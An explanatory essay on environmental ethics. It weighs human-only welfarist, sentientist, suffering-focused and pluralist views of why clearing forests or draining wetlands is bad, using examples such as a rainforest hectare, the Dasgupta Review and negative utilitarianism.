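# Does the environment matter only because of suffering? Welfarist, suffering-focused and pluralist accounts of environmental harm

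## What the disagreement is about

Environmental ethics is the branch of philosophy that asks how people ought to treat the natural world and what in it has value. Welfare economics asks how to judge policies by their effects on how well people live. Both fields have to say what makes environmental damage bad. Few people doubt that pollution, deforestation and climate change are bad partly because they hurt people. People disagree more about animals, and more still about things that feel nothing, such as a plant species, a wetland or a forest as a whole.

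### A hectare of rainforest

Suppose a farmer clears one hectare of tropical rainforest, a square a hundred metres on each side, to make pasture. The tropics lost 4.3 million hectares of primary rainforest in 2025, down from 6.7 million in 2024, according to the World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (2026). The institute estimates that the 2024 losses released 3.1 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, or roughly 460 tonnes a hectare, which will warm the climate for people and animals everywhere.

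Clearing also heats the land around it. Reddington, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical deforestation is associated with considerable heat-related mortality*, used satellite data to compare surface temperatures over lost forest with those over neighbouring land that had kept its trees. They attributed about 0.45 °C of warming across the cleared areas between 2001 and 2020 to deforestation. They then combined this warming with population maps and published estimates of how heat raises death rates, and calculated about 28,000 extra deaths a year. They did not count deaths directly, so the figure is only as reliable as the published estimates they used. Spread over the 160 million hectares lost in those two decades, it comes to about one death a year for every 5,600 hectares, so the farmer's own share is tiny but recurs every year.

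In *The invisible harm* (2017), a review of the Australian evidence, legal scholar Hugh Finn and veterinary pathologist Nahiid Stephens report a scientific consensus that most of the animals on a site, and sometimes all of them, die when people remove its vegetation. Falling trees and machinery kill some at once. In one logging study, 17% of the 65 possums found in the hollows of felled trees had died in the fall. Many survivors stay close to the cleared ground because they know no other, and die over the following days or months from hunger, exposure, injury or predators. Finn and Stephens estimate that clearing in Queensland and New South Wales kills more than 50 million mammals, birds and reptiles a year. Official figures show the two states were clearing about 310,000 hectares a year, so that is roughly 160 animals a hectare. This figure leaves out frogs and insects, and because it comes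 from Australian country, the number for a hectare of rainforest could be quite different.

The hardest thing to know is whether the farmer also drives a species extinct. Botanists long believed that farm clearing in the 1980s had wiped out ninety plant species on Centinela, a ridge in coastal Ecuador. Harvard University's *Modern mass extinction event in an Ecuadorean cloud forest* reports that a later team accounted for all but one of them, some elsewhere in South America and some in surviving scraps of forest, often smaller than an acre. The team also found a canopy tree new to science, of which perhaps fifteen were alive there. The feared mass extinction had not happened, but someone who cleared the wrong hectare on Centinela could still eliminate a species before anyone had named it.

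### Four answers

The accounts disagree about why clearing that hectare was bad. Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. A sentient being can have experiences that feel good or bad. Possums are sentient, but trees, as far as anyone knows, are not. Welfarists hold that only the welfare of individuals makes outcomes better or worse. They disagree about whose welfare counts and whether suffering should weigh more than happiness.

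Human-only welfarists count only the welfare of people, as cost-benefit analysis usually does. They count the heat that the neighbours endure and the harm that the carbon does to people now and later. The possums and the tree count only through their value to people, who might have hunted the possums, found a drug in the bark, or cared that the tree was there. Economists call the last of these existence value, meaning what people would pay for a species or place to exist even if they never use it. Human-only welfarists can therefore assign a positive value to a plant that nobody will ever visit.

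Sentientist welfarists count the welfare of every sentient being, so besides the human losses they include each injured animal's pain and the loss of whatever good life it would have gone on to have. They still don't count damage to the tree as a harm in itself. The tree matters because of the creatures that fed on it or sheltered in it.

People with suffering-focused views prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness, some of them absolutely. They count the suffering of the crushed possum, the starving one and the neighbour with heatstroke. They give less weight to the pleasant years the possum would have enjoyed, and those who hold the absolute version give them none.

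Value pluralists hold that several kinds of thing are valuable for their own sake and that none of these values reduces to another. Here those things are welfare and some part of nature, whether species, ecosystems or wild places. Pluralists count the welfare losses and count the extinction of the tree as a further loss, even if the tree never benefited any creature. In *Here's What's Wrong with Effective Altruism*, the environmental writer Marris (2023) takes a pluralist position against effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means. She argues that its followers consider only beings that can suffer and so leave out the worth of a species or a wetland.

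The farmer's gain also matters on all four positions, because a poor family with a new source of food and income is better off. None of them implies that the forest should have been preserved no matter what.

Ecocentrists, like pluralists, find value in nature itself. Washington, Taylor and colleagues, in *Statement of Commitment to Ecocentrism*, find it in the whole of nature, including the parts that are not alive. Some ecocentrists go further and tie an individual's worth to what it contributes to its ecosystem, so a common animal counts for less than a rare one. McShane (2009) recounts in *Environmental Ethics* that critics have called this view "eco-fascism". Pluralists avoid the charge because they also value each animal's welfare in its own right.

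### Means, ends and things that can be wronged

The Devil's Hole pupfish lives in a single pool in the Nevada desert and can survive in water several times saltier than the sea. Studying its kidneys might one day help doctors understand renal disease. If so, the fish has value as a means. But the biologist Phil Pister, who worked to save desert fishes, thought they should survive whether or not they were useful. When colleagues asked what good the fish was, Pister asked them what good they were. Callicott (1995) tells this story in *Intrinsic Value in Nature* to explain what philosophers call final value, the value a thing has for its own sake and not as a means.

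Most writers on the environment say "intrinsic value" instead, which has caused much confusion. O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, separated three meanings: final value, value that depends only on a thing's own internal properties, and value that exists whatever anybody thinks about it. An argument that shifts from one meaning to another is invalid. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, gives the example of the Cape Barren goose, an Australian bird. It was close to extinction in the 1970s, and protecting every breeding pair was extremely important. Some twenty years later the geese had recovered so well that they were sometimes a nuisance. A breeding pair in the 1990s had the same internal properties as a pair in the 1970s, but its survival mattered far less. So if a pair's value rests partly on rarity, it cannot be "intrinsic" in the second sense.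 It may still be final value, since people can care about a rare thing both for its own sake and because it is rare.

Final value also differs from moral standing, which means being the kind of thing that can itself be wronged or owed something. The ecologist Newman, in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, illustrates the difference with works of art. People value a painting for its own sake, and somebody who burns it may wrong the people who love it but does not wrong the painting. A possum can be wronged, because things can go well or badly for it. Newman argues that an ecosystem can function well or badly but has no point of view from which this is good or bad. A pluralist can accept all of this and still hold that the loss of the forest is a loss in itself, beyond its effects on anyone's welfare.

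Newman thinks that this retreat seriously weakens the pluralist's position. Conservationists usually want duties that bind everyone, including people who do not care about forests, and in Newman's view the kind of value a painting has supplies only indirect reasons that depend on somebody's caring. This argument confuses whether a reason applies to everyone with whether anyone owes it to the protected thing to act on that reason. If it is true that a painting is worth keeping, then even a person with no interest in art has a reason not to burn it, although the painting cannot be wronged. McShane makes the more general point that the link between intrinsic value and moral standing depends on the rest of one's moral theory, not on the concept of value alone.

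Even if all value comes from human attitudes, things other than human beings can matter for their own sake. O'Neill shows this by distinguishing the source of value from its object. A person who believes that values are nothing more than attitudes can have an attitude about anything, including the fate of rainforests after human extinction, and can deplore what the last human alive might do to the remaining forests. The philosopher W. D. Ross, by contrast, believed that facts about value hold whatever people think of them, but also that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. Settling whether value is objective therefore does not settle whether a forest has any, and none of the four positions depends on the answer.

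### Individuals, species and ecosystems

We cannot tell how individual animals are feeling from the condition of their species or ecosystem. A species does well when its numbers, range and genetic variety hold up, and an ecosystem does well when it is stable and recovers from shocks. A growing population can consist largely of hungry animals, and wildlife managers may cull healthy animals of one species to keep another from dying out.

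Official decisions often consider only one of the two. Finn and Stephens found that the land-clearing laws of five Australian states listed harms including lost biodiversity, salty soils, poorer water quality and greenhouse gases, but did not mention the welfare of the animals on the land. When assessors considered animals, they looked mostly at threatened species and effects on whole populations, so they did not count the death of a common possum. A purely sentientist assessment would count the 160 animals, but would count the last fifteen trees of a kind only for what they did for the animals.

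The two concerns often favour the same action, because a population declines when its members die or fail to breed, and Finn and Stephens expect attention to individual harm to help conservation too. The philosopher Bryan Norton made a broader claim, the convergence hypothesis, that people who value nature only for human reasons and people who value it for itself will recommend the same environmental policies. This is plausible for the farmer's hectare, because all four positions contain a reason to leave the forest standing, and if the pasture brings in little, that reason may be decisive in each.

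### Where the reasons pull apart

The accounts stop agreeing once the other harms are removed. Suppose that the farmer compensates the neighbours in full, pays to store 460 tonnes of carbon dioxide permanently elsewhere, and moves every animal unhurt to good habitat with room to spare. The remaining loss is the tree species, whose fifteen individuals all stood on that hectare. Human-only welfarists can now object only if people would have used the tree or minded its loss. Sentientist welfarists and people with a suffering-focused view can also object if animals will miss it or suffer without it. If none of these conditions holds, only pluralists can still object, and they must explain how serious the loss is.

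In other cases the reasons conflict directly. If feral pigs are eating a rare plant to extinction, pluralists have a reason to kill the pigs that sentientists may lack. Newman imagines a reserve whose managers forbid hunting and clearing for the sake of the forest itself, although an Indigenous community has lived from that forest for generations. The managers could accept that both the forest and the community have value of their own and still not know what to do. Peter Singer, the best-known sentientist, put a similar difficulty to Marris, arguing that if biodiversity has value apart from animal welfare, there is no way to compare that value with suffering.

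Wild animal suffering is an awkward case for welfarists too. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that many wild animals plausibly have lives worse than nothing. If so, clearing a forest may prevent more suffering than it causes. Marris rejects the premise and points to the pleasures of basking lizards and well-fed predators. The premise is partly factual, so new evidence about animal lives could change a welfarist's verdict on clearing the forest without necessarily changing a pluralist's.

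### How the dispute arose

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, the arguments took their present shape in the 1970s. In 1949 the American forester Aldo Leopold had proposed judging an act by whether it helps keep the whole community of living things intact, stable and beautiful, but he did not develop the idea into a full theory. In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley attacked the assumption that only human interests matter as "human chauvinism". In 1975 the American philosopher Holmes Rolston argued that protecting species is a moral duty. The same year Singer published *Animal Liberation*, which extended equal concern to all beings that can suffer, and only to them.

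Critics of human-centred ethics had different aims, though for a while they seemed united. Animal advocates cared about individual animals, while many environmentalists cared about wholes, such as species and ecosystems, and were ready to sacrifice individuals for them. According to McShane, the divide grew so wide that some theorists came to treat animal rights as a separate field, though by 2009 it had begun to narrow.

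In 1972 the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that trees and other natural objects should have standing in court, much as corporations do. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, was then fighting a Disney resort in a remote Californian valley. It lost narrowly in the US Supreme Court because it declined to show that the project would injure the club or its members. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied to Stone in 1974 that only things with interests can have standing, in law or in morals, because to represent something is to represent its interests. Ecologists still disagree about this. In the Conguillío Statement, 33 ecologists ask their profession to consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems. Newman's main objection, which is close to Feinberg's, is that an ecosystem has no interests to consider.

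## The argument that only the welfare of sentient beings counts

Feinberg and Newman both deny that an ecosystem has interests. Welfarists often think this is enough to show that nature has no value of its own, but the inference takes more than one step. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. Things can go better or worse for a being only if that being can feel.
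3. Forests, species and ecosystems cannot feel.

"Someone" includes possums as well as people. If the premises are true, a forest cannot be made worse off, so clearing one makes the world worse only through its effects on people and animals. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks losing the last fifteen trees of a species is bad in itself has to reject a premise.

Some writers accept the conclusion. The economist Treich (2022), in *The Dasgupta Review and the problem of anthropocentrism*, holds that a loss of biodiversity matters morally only if it changes the welfare of sentient animals. The blogger Matthew Adelstein agrees in the essay *Against Nature*, because only individuals, not species, have experiences.

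### Worse for whom?

Taken literally, the first premise is too strong even for welfarists, although it is attractive because it is hard to see what there is to regret in an event that leaves nobody worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why it is too strong with the non-identity problem. Suppose a government can either conserve its soils and forests or deplete them. The choice will affect where people live and whom they meet, so after a century or two, different individuals will exist under each policy. If the people on the depleted land have hard lives that are still worth living, depletion has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most people still think that depletion is the worse policy.

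Welfarists can reword the premise to say that outcomes differ in value only because of how much welfare the individuals in them have, whether or not the same individuals exist in each outcome. This deals with Parfit's case, but it gives up much of what made the premise persuasive. A welfarist who calls depletion bad although it leaves no one worse off cannot dismiss the extinction of a tree species by asking who is worse off.

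Some values also seem to belong to no one in particular. W. D. Ross asked readers to imagine two worlds with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought the first world plainly better. An impartial welfarist has to call them equally good, since each contains the same levels of welfare. If Ross was right, the first premise is false even in its reworded form. But a sentientist could accept that it matters whether people deserve their happiness and still see no value in a forest that nobody experiences.

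Adelstein defends the premise with the Pareto principle, a standard principle in economics. It holds that a change is good overall if it is good for everyone. Anyone who gives nature a fixed value of its own must sometimes reject this. Suppose 1,000 people and animals live around a forest, each with a welfare of 10, and a pluralist values the survival of its rare tree species at 200 units of welfare. The total is 10,200. Felling the trees would raise everyone's welfare to 10.1 but reduce the total to 10,100, so the pluralist prefers to keep the trees although every individual would be better off without them. Giving the species a lower value does not remove the conflict, because its loss would still outweigh a small enough gain for everyone.

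A pluralist could avoid this by letting nature count only when two outcomes are exactly equal in welfare. The tree would then be worth saving if the farmer had fully compensated the neighbours and moved every animal unhurt, but the slightest gain in total welfare would justify felling it, and few conservationists would accept that. Most pluralists will instead reject the Pareto principle in such cases. Adelstein illustrates the principle with a medicine that makes everybody better off. Pluralists accept the principle in that case, because only welfare is at stake, but dispute it when everybody gains a little from an extinction. The principle shows what pluralists have to reject, but it is too close to the disputed premise that only welfare counts to be independent evidence for that premise.

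### A tree's own good

Biocentrists, who think that every living thing matters morally, reject the second premise. *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism* (Carter 2005) traces how philosophers reached this position by broadening older theories. Kantians first extended respect from rational beings to animals that experience their own lives. Paul Taylor then extended it to all organisms, giving a Kantian foundation to the ethic Albert Schweitzer had put forward in the 1920s.

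Taylor argued that every organism is a goal-directed system with a good of its own. A plant grows towards the light, and people can judge events from its standpoint even though it isn't aware of anything. The teaching outline *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* gives the example of people carving tunnels for cars through giant sequoias, which harmed the trees without causing them pain.

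Kenneth Goodpaster argued that if ethics is centrally about doing good and avoiding harm, it should cover whatever can receive a benefit or a harm. Attfield builds on this in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*. Attfield defines flourishing as developing most of the inherited capacities characteristic of one's kind, which a tree can do or fail to do. Attfield also argues that a person's health does not depend on what the person feels or wants at the time, since it can improve or decline during sleep or a coma, and that a tree can be healthy or sick in the same way.

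Frederik Kaufman objected that this reasoning would give interests to machines. Oil is good for a tractor, which can run well or badly, but nobody thinks we owe the tractor anything. Attfield replies that a tractor's good depends entirely on the purposes of the people who make and use it, whereas a tree's comes from its own nature. This answers the tractor case, but Attfield also accepts that an organism's origin is irrelevant, so that an oak that came into existence by chance would have the same interests as one grown from an acorn. By that reasoning, a machine that grew, repaired itself and made copies of itself should have interests too, whoever designed it.

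Sentientists answer more directly that a tree can function well or badly, but that this is not welfare because nothing matters to the tree. Even in animals, good functioning does not always mean good welfare. Male antechinuses, mouse-sized marsupials from Australia, die after a single mating season, when a surge of stress hormones makes their immune systems collapse. Their bodies are doing what evolution shaped them to do. A male that never came into breeding condition would be functioning badly, but he would probably live longer and suffer less. If good functioning does not amount to welfare in an antechinus, it is hard to see why it should in a tree.

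*The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) reports that scientists who study animals have moved in the same direction. Conservationists traditionally judged a wild animal's welfare by whether it could behave as its species normally does. But males of some species naturally injure or kill one another in fights, and captive orangutans can enjoy unnatural activities such as computer games. Researchers now pay more attention to whether animals get what they want and how their lives feel to them.

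Attfield argues more convincingly that interests go beyond feelings. A person whose friends deceive her may be content and still be worse off than she thinks. Sentientists can accept this, because the second premise is about who can have welfare, not what welfare consists of. Even if a deceived person loses something without noticing, it does not follow that a being that has never been aware of anything can gain or lose.

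Biocentrists can also say that a tree's health matters in its own right, without calling it welfare. They would then be rejecting the first premise, as pluralists do, rather than the second. They still have to decide how much health matters. Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, objects in its *Wild animal suffering video course* that biocentrism implies we should try to minimise the deaths of bacteria. Biocentrists could reply that a bacterium counts for almost nothing, but if a tree counts for only slightly more, its health will rarely change a decision.

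### Can an ecosystem be well off?

The third premise is mostly a matter of science. Sandler and Palmer report general agreement that mammals and birds are sentient, and strong evidence that reptiles, amphibians, bony fish and cephalopods such as octopuses are too. Recent research supports adding crabs and their relatives, while scientists still disagree about insects. Treich cites a 2019 review in which Lincoln Taiz and colleagues put the likelihood of plant consciousness at effectively nil. Treich suggests this is because brains use a lot of energy and an organism that cannot move would gain little from having one. An ecosystem has no brain either, though many of the animals in it do.

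Taylor argued that trees have a good of their own even though they have no feelings, but this is harder to argue for ecosystems. A tree's parts have functions because natural selection preserved what helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. Ecosystems do not generally reproduce as units, so nothing comparable determines what they are for. When a clear lake turns green with algae, some species lose and others gain, and it is not obvious in what sense the lake itself is worse off.

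Fleurbaey and Leppanen (2021), in *Toward a theory of ecosystem well-being*, ask how well off the organisms in an ecosystem are, and how to compare organisms of different species. They reject the common assumption that any two organisms are equally well off once each has reached its full capacity. That assumption implies that a mouse that lives out its two years does as well as a tortoise that lives for a hundred, whereas they hold that a short natural lifespan is itself a disadvantage. They propose two principles instead. First, an organism with both lower capacities and lower achievements than another is worse off. Second, an organism that specialises in something, such as moving, thinking or feeling, is better off the more it cares about that activity. So a swift, which spends most of its life in the air, is better off if it wants to fly, and a swift and a mole can both be well off in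 very different ways.

*Toward a theory of ecosystem well-being* concludes that it looks possible to develop methods for assessing the collective well-being of communities of many species, although serious difficulties remain. This is consistent with the third premise, since on the paper's account an ecosystem does well when its members do well. The paper's first principle gives some reason to doubt the second premise, because one could compare the capacities of organisms that feel nothing. But the principle about specialisation applies only to organisms that care about something, and as far as anyone knows, plants do not.

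### Why the argument does not stop at people

None of the premises mentions human beings, so anyone who uses them to deny that forests matter in themselves must also accept that a possum's pain makes the world worse, whether or not any person minds. This conflicts with how economists normally work, since they usually count only human welfare.

Carlier and Treich (2020), in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics*, imagine aliens who conquer the Earth. The aliens are far more intelligent than we are, and their society is rich and largely egalitarian. Their economists have sophisticated theories of fairness that apply only to aliens. The aliens work to save humans from extinction for the sake of biodiversity, but they also eat humans, and some pay extra for humans raised free-range. Most readers will think the alien economists should also count human welfare, so human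 economists who leave out animal welfare need to explain why their own case is different.

Babies and some people with severe dementia lack reason and language, but hardly anyone thinks their pain doesn't count, so lacking these abilities can't justify ignoring animals' pain. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, and Peter Singer made it central to the case for animals. One could answer that what matters is belonging to our species. That would protect the babies, but aliens could use the same reasoning to dismiss human pain.

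A more practical defence is that governments answer to their citizens, so policy should reflect what citizens value, including how much they care about animals. Treich objects that if people cared nothing for animals, the animals' suffering would not count, although it would hurt just as much. Treich also argues that people's concern is a poor guide to animals' interests. People tend to sympathise more with species closely related to ours, and in surveys they may value saving ten birds about as highly as saving a thousand. Future generations do not vote either, yet economists count their welfare directly when they estimate the harm from climate change.

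Carlier and Treich propose that economists count animals directly, at least sometimes, by adding each animal's welfare, with some weight, to the sum of human welfare. This changes which policies look best. In 1992 Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson modelled an economy in which the welfare of farm animals counts, and found that a tax on meat is generally not enough. A tax reduces the number of animals that farmers raise but does not improve their lives, so governments also need rules on how farmers treat them. Counting animals' welfare is difficult because there is no agreed scale for comparing a cow's welfare with a person's. But leaving the cow out gives her welfare a weight of zero, which contradicts the second premise.

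### The Dasgupta Review

The most prominent recent work of human-only welfarism is the Dasgupta Review (2021), a study of the economics of biodiversity that the economist Partha Dasgupta wrote for the UK Treasury. Its central message is that people are embedded in nature and are using it up. By some estimates we demand 1.7 times what the biosphere can sustainably supply, and Dasgupta thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher. Treich calls the Review masterly but finds it strange that Dasgupta insists humans are part of nature and then treats them as the only part with value of its own. The Review's main measure of biodiversity is net primary productivity, the rate at which an ecosystem produces biomass, which doesn't measure how well the animals there live.

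In the Review, Dasgupta defends this human-only approach by arguing that innumerable systems of thought find value beyond human beings, including many in which a rock or a river is sacred, and that only a few of the world's species are known to feel. Treich answers that having many alternatives is no reason to choose the human-only one. The few species known to feel include mammals, birds and fish, which together number in the billions. Elsewhere, Dasgupta stresses that plants and animals without grammatical language have limited mental capacities. Treich objects that this puts dogs in the same category as daisies, and that the ability to feel is more relevant to moral standing than grammar is.

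The second reason is strategic. Dasgupta argues that if biodiversity is worth protecting for purely human reasons, it must be worth protecting even more once we add its other values. In an afterword, *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2022), he says he wanted to show that people were doing themselves untold harm without entering controversies about nature's intrinsic value. He points out that the Review does discuss intrinsic value and moral standing, and replies to Treich that it is easy to quote philosophers on the subject but harder to explain why societies so consistently let economics override even what they hold sacred.

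This is a sensible way to persuade a finance ministry, but it gives a safe underestimate of a conservation policy's value only if the values that Dasgupta leaves out are positive overall. If the policy hurts animals overall, counting only its value to people overstates the case for it.

Treich gives examples of both kinds. Protecting the blue whale is good for whales and for people who want them to exist, and Dasgupta cites a model in which it would also earn whalers more money in the long run, because the population would be larger. Eating less meat benefits both people and animals. Livestock and their feed take up about 80% of the world's agricultural land, and farmers raise and kill about 80 billion land animals a year, many of them in cramped and painful conditions. But in a model by Romain Espinosa and Treich, giving animals more weight is a reason to raise fewer of them only if their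 lives are worse than no life at all.

Elsewhere the interests conflict. In 1995 wolves were reintroduced to Yellowstone National Park after a seventy-year absence, because elk were eating so many aspen shoots that the trees could not reproduce. A wolf kills about 20 elk a year. The surviving elk hide in the woods, where they eat less well, and living with predators can cause prey animals something like chronic stress in humans. Elk can also starve when there are too many of them, so Treich does not conclude that bringing back the wolves was wrong, but objects that people who judge such projects usually leave out the elk's welfare.

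Campaigns against invasive species raise the same problem. On Great Bird Island, off Antigua, conservationists killed the rats that lived alongside the Antiguan racer, the world's rarest snake. The snake's numbers then rose twentyfold across four islands. Some poisons used against other invasive animals are very cruel. Yellow phosphorus, for example, destroys the gut and liver of feral pigs over several days. Treich wants conservationists to weigh this suffering against the benefits and use gentler methods where they can.

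Sentientists would find it harder to see a benefit in the killing of ruddy ducks in Europe. People brought these American ducks to Europe, where some have produced hybrids with the native white-headed duck. According to Animal Ethics, the two species play the same role in their ecosystems, so the killing protects no ecosystem and only keeps the two kinds of duck distinct. If that is right, sentientist welfarists have no reason to support it unless people mind losing the white-headed duck or the hybrids have worse lives. Pluralists do have a reason, although they could still decide that it does not justify shooting the ducks.

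### Adelstein's torture orchestra

Adelstein argues that replacing animals that have wretched lives with others that have much better lives is an improvement, even if a species disappears. Treich approaches this conclusion more cautiously. Adelstein praises the campaign that cleared North America of the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. Because Adelstein believes that most wild animals have terrible lives, Adelstein also wants to reduce the extent of wild nature.

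The essay argues against valuing ecosystems for themselves with the example of an orchestra that makes beautiful music by torturing animals. Local people want to replace it with a clean power plant, but its admirers insist that it has intrinsic value. We would think these admirers mad, and Adelstein sees no difference if the torture is natural and we see the beauty instead of hearing it.

Pluralists can also favor closing the orchestra, since they think that music has value but that torture is much worse. Adelstein concedes that it is at least somewhat understandable to treat biodiversity as one value among many, and most harshly criticizes people who treat it as the main thing that matters. The example is also lopsided, since it weighs terrible suffering against an evening's entertainment. If the music came from the last players of an ancient tradition and the only harm was mild discomfort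 to one mouse, far fewer people would want to close the orchestra.

Adelstein also finds it ridiculous that, if diversity were valuable, beetles in a cave would become more valuable when their relatives outside died. But people do care more about the last copy of a book than about one of thousands, and the Cape Barren goose mattered more when it was rare. Another of Adelstein's objections is that diversity sometimes increases after a mass extinction, so anyone who values diversity might have to welcome one. That follows only for someone who wants as many species as possible in the long run, not for someone who values the species that exist now.

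The best environmentalist answer, from a reader of *Against Nature*, does not depend on nature having value. Suppose a young Martian studied the Earth for five minutes, decided that humans looked miserable and wiped us out for our own good. We would object that the Martian knew far too little to do something so irreversible. Humans likewise know little about how wild animals feel, and a commenter on the related post *Rewilding Is Extremely Bad* points out that the most numerous ones might not be sentient. We also struggle to predict the effects of removing a species. Another reader, an ecologist by training, noted that diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, and that killing off wolves can let elk multiply until they strip the vegetation and many species starve.

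A sentientist welfarist can accept all of this, because it concerns what we know and not what has value. Someone who spares a forest today can still clear it in fifty years, but nobody can bring back an extinct species. However, if most wild lives are bad, every year of waiting adds suffering. The case for waiting also weakens as people learn more about animal lives, so it supports caution about nature only while our ignorance lasts.

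An outcome can also be better without it being permissible to bring it about. The philosopher Johannsen believes that the vast majority of sentient wild animals live bad lives, and rejects the idea that we should value harmful natural processes for their own sake. Johannsen still opposes destroying habitats to reduce the suffering, on the moderate deontological view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce somewhat better results. The three premises are about what makes outcomes worse, so a person could accept all three and still refuse to bulldoze the forest.

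## Giving suffering priority over happiness

Someone who accepts all three premises still has to decide how to weigh suffering against happiness. A possum killed by a falling tree loses the good days it would have had, but also avoids the bad ones. Two people can agree on how good or bad each of those days would have been and still disagree about whether the forest was worth keeping, because one of them gives the bad days more weight.

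The best-known theory that gives suffering priority over happiness is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* traces the idea mainly to Karl Popper, who wrote in the 1940s that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. Magnus Vinding's reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, finds much older roots in Epicurus and Buddhist ethics.

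### How much priority?

Ord sorts the versions by how much they let happiness count. On the weighted view, happiness and suffering both count, but suffering counts for more, so a lot of happiness is needed to make up for it. On the threshold view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it, although happiness can outweigh lesser pains. On the strict view, only suffering counts, and happiness matters only when it helps to prevent suffering. Ord also describes a similar view on which happiness counts but cannot outweigh even a pinprick, so it matters only when choosing between options with equal suffering.

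A person can also focus on relieving suffering without holding any of these views. Ord thinks it perfectly reasonable for ordinary utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, to spend most of their effort on this if it does the most good.

People with suffering-focused views can also care about things other than suffering. In a general introduction to these views, Knutsson and Vinding include people who balance the reduction of suffering against respect for autonomy, people who also care about virtues such as patience, and people who give suffering priority in politics but not in private life. Popper combined the priority of reducing suffering with two other principles, tolerance for the tolerant and resistance to tyranny. A suffering-focused person can also value a species for its own sake. She might put extreme suffering before everything else and still think that, if two outcomes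 contain equal amounts of it, the one in which a rare tree species survives is better.

### A wetland in numbers

Imagine a proposal to drain a wetland whose animals together have 100 units of happiness and 80 units of suffering a year. Nothing sentient would live on the drained land.

| How suffering counts | Happiness | Suffering | Yearly balance | Effect of draining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally with happiness | 100 | 80 | +20 | loss of 20 |
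| Twice as much | 100 | 160 | −60 | gain of 60 |
| Only suffering counts | 0 | 80 | −80 | gain of 80 |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the killing and displacement of the animals and all effects on people. Scientists and philosophers still dispute whether real wild animals experience more happiness or suffering. In this example, even a mild priority for suffering is enough to favour draining, because the weight on suffering only has to exceed 1.25 (80 × 1.25 = 100). With 800 units of happiness instead of 100, the weight would have to exceed 10.

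On the threshold view, the choice depends on whether any of the 80 units is extreme, which the totals don't show. If a few are, draining the wetland is an improvement however happy the other animals may be. If none are, and lesser pains count equally with pleasures, the wetland should stay. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) holds in *Three types of negative utilitarianism* that the weighted, threshold and strict versions lead to roughly the same practical conclusions. That is plausible if extreme suffering is common in nature, but for a wetland without any, the threshold view would reach a different conclusion from the other two.

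### Happy lives nobody creates

Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child whose life would contain only agony. Far fewer think it would be wrong for a couple to decide against having a happy child. Knutsson and Vinding explain the difference by saying that the tormented child is a victim, whereas not conceiving the happy child deprives no one. Vinding used to believe that a universe without sentient life would be tragic, and explains why he gave up that belief in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023).

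Others hold that creating an ecstatic person makes the world better, just as creating a miserable one makes it worse. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's merely possible persons*, point out that both claims would be easy to justify if existing could be better or worse for a person than never existing. But that seems to require that things can be better or worse for her in a world where she does not exist. This puzzle applies to misery as well as joy, since if a miserable person is never conceived, no one has been spared. So the puzzle alone doesn't favour giving priority to suffering. Those who accept the asymmetry have to add that a person's misery counts against creating her while her joy does not count in favour, which is close to what they set out to prove.

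The asymmetry would greatly change the assessment of draining the wetland, because most of the animals that will ever live there do not exist yet. Suppose that each animal lives for one year and that draining costs this year's animals 20 units on balance. Later generations will never be born, so their missing happiness does not count as a loss, but each year without their 80 units of suffering counts as a gain. Over ten years, draining produces a net gain of 700 units, even with no extra weight on the suffering of animals now alive. If future happiness counted too, draining would produce a net loss of 200 units.

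### Sympathy for intense suffering

Vinding's own argument, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, is about how bad suffering can get. It challenges the assumption that for any suffering there is some amount of happiness that would outweigh it. Vinding says that the founders of utilitarianism, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, never argued for this assumption. We usually ask whether the sufferer thinks the pleasure is worth the pain. But some sufferers think that nothing could be worth it, and we can imagine someone in a state of bliss who thinks that it would justify any agony. Vinding proposes settling this conflict by siding with those who are worst off and giving absolute priority to preventing suffering that the sufferer, even if only for a moment, finds impossible to outweigh.

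In 1973, at the age of 25, Dax Cowart lost much of his hands, eyes and ears in a propane explosion, and doctors then treated him for ten months against his will. He went on to earn a law degree, marry and live what he considered a happy life, but he still wished that he had died instead. His judgment is hard to dismiss because he made it knowing how good his later years had been. Another survivor might look back and decide that the agony had been worth it. Vinding's principle would still give priority to what she thought at the worst moment, and it isn't obvious why that should override her later judgment.

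Animals can't make such judgements. Vinding argues that suffering as intense as the kind people say nothing can outweigh should have the same priority in beings who can't say so. His examples include animals that predators eat alive, sometimes over several hours. If being eaten alive counts as extreme suffering, few wetlands are free of it.

Vinding also appeals to common sense. In one example, two children must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it. One would love it and the other would find it very unpleasant. Vinding thinks most of us would side with the second child, and that many of us would do so no matter how many other children would love the ride.

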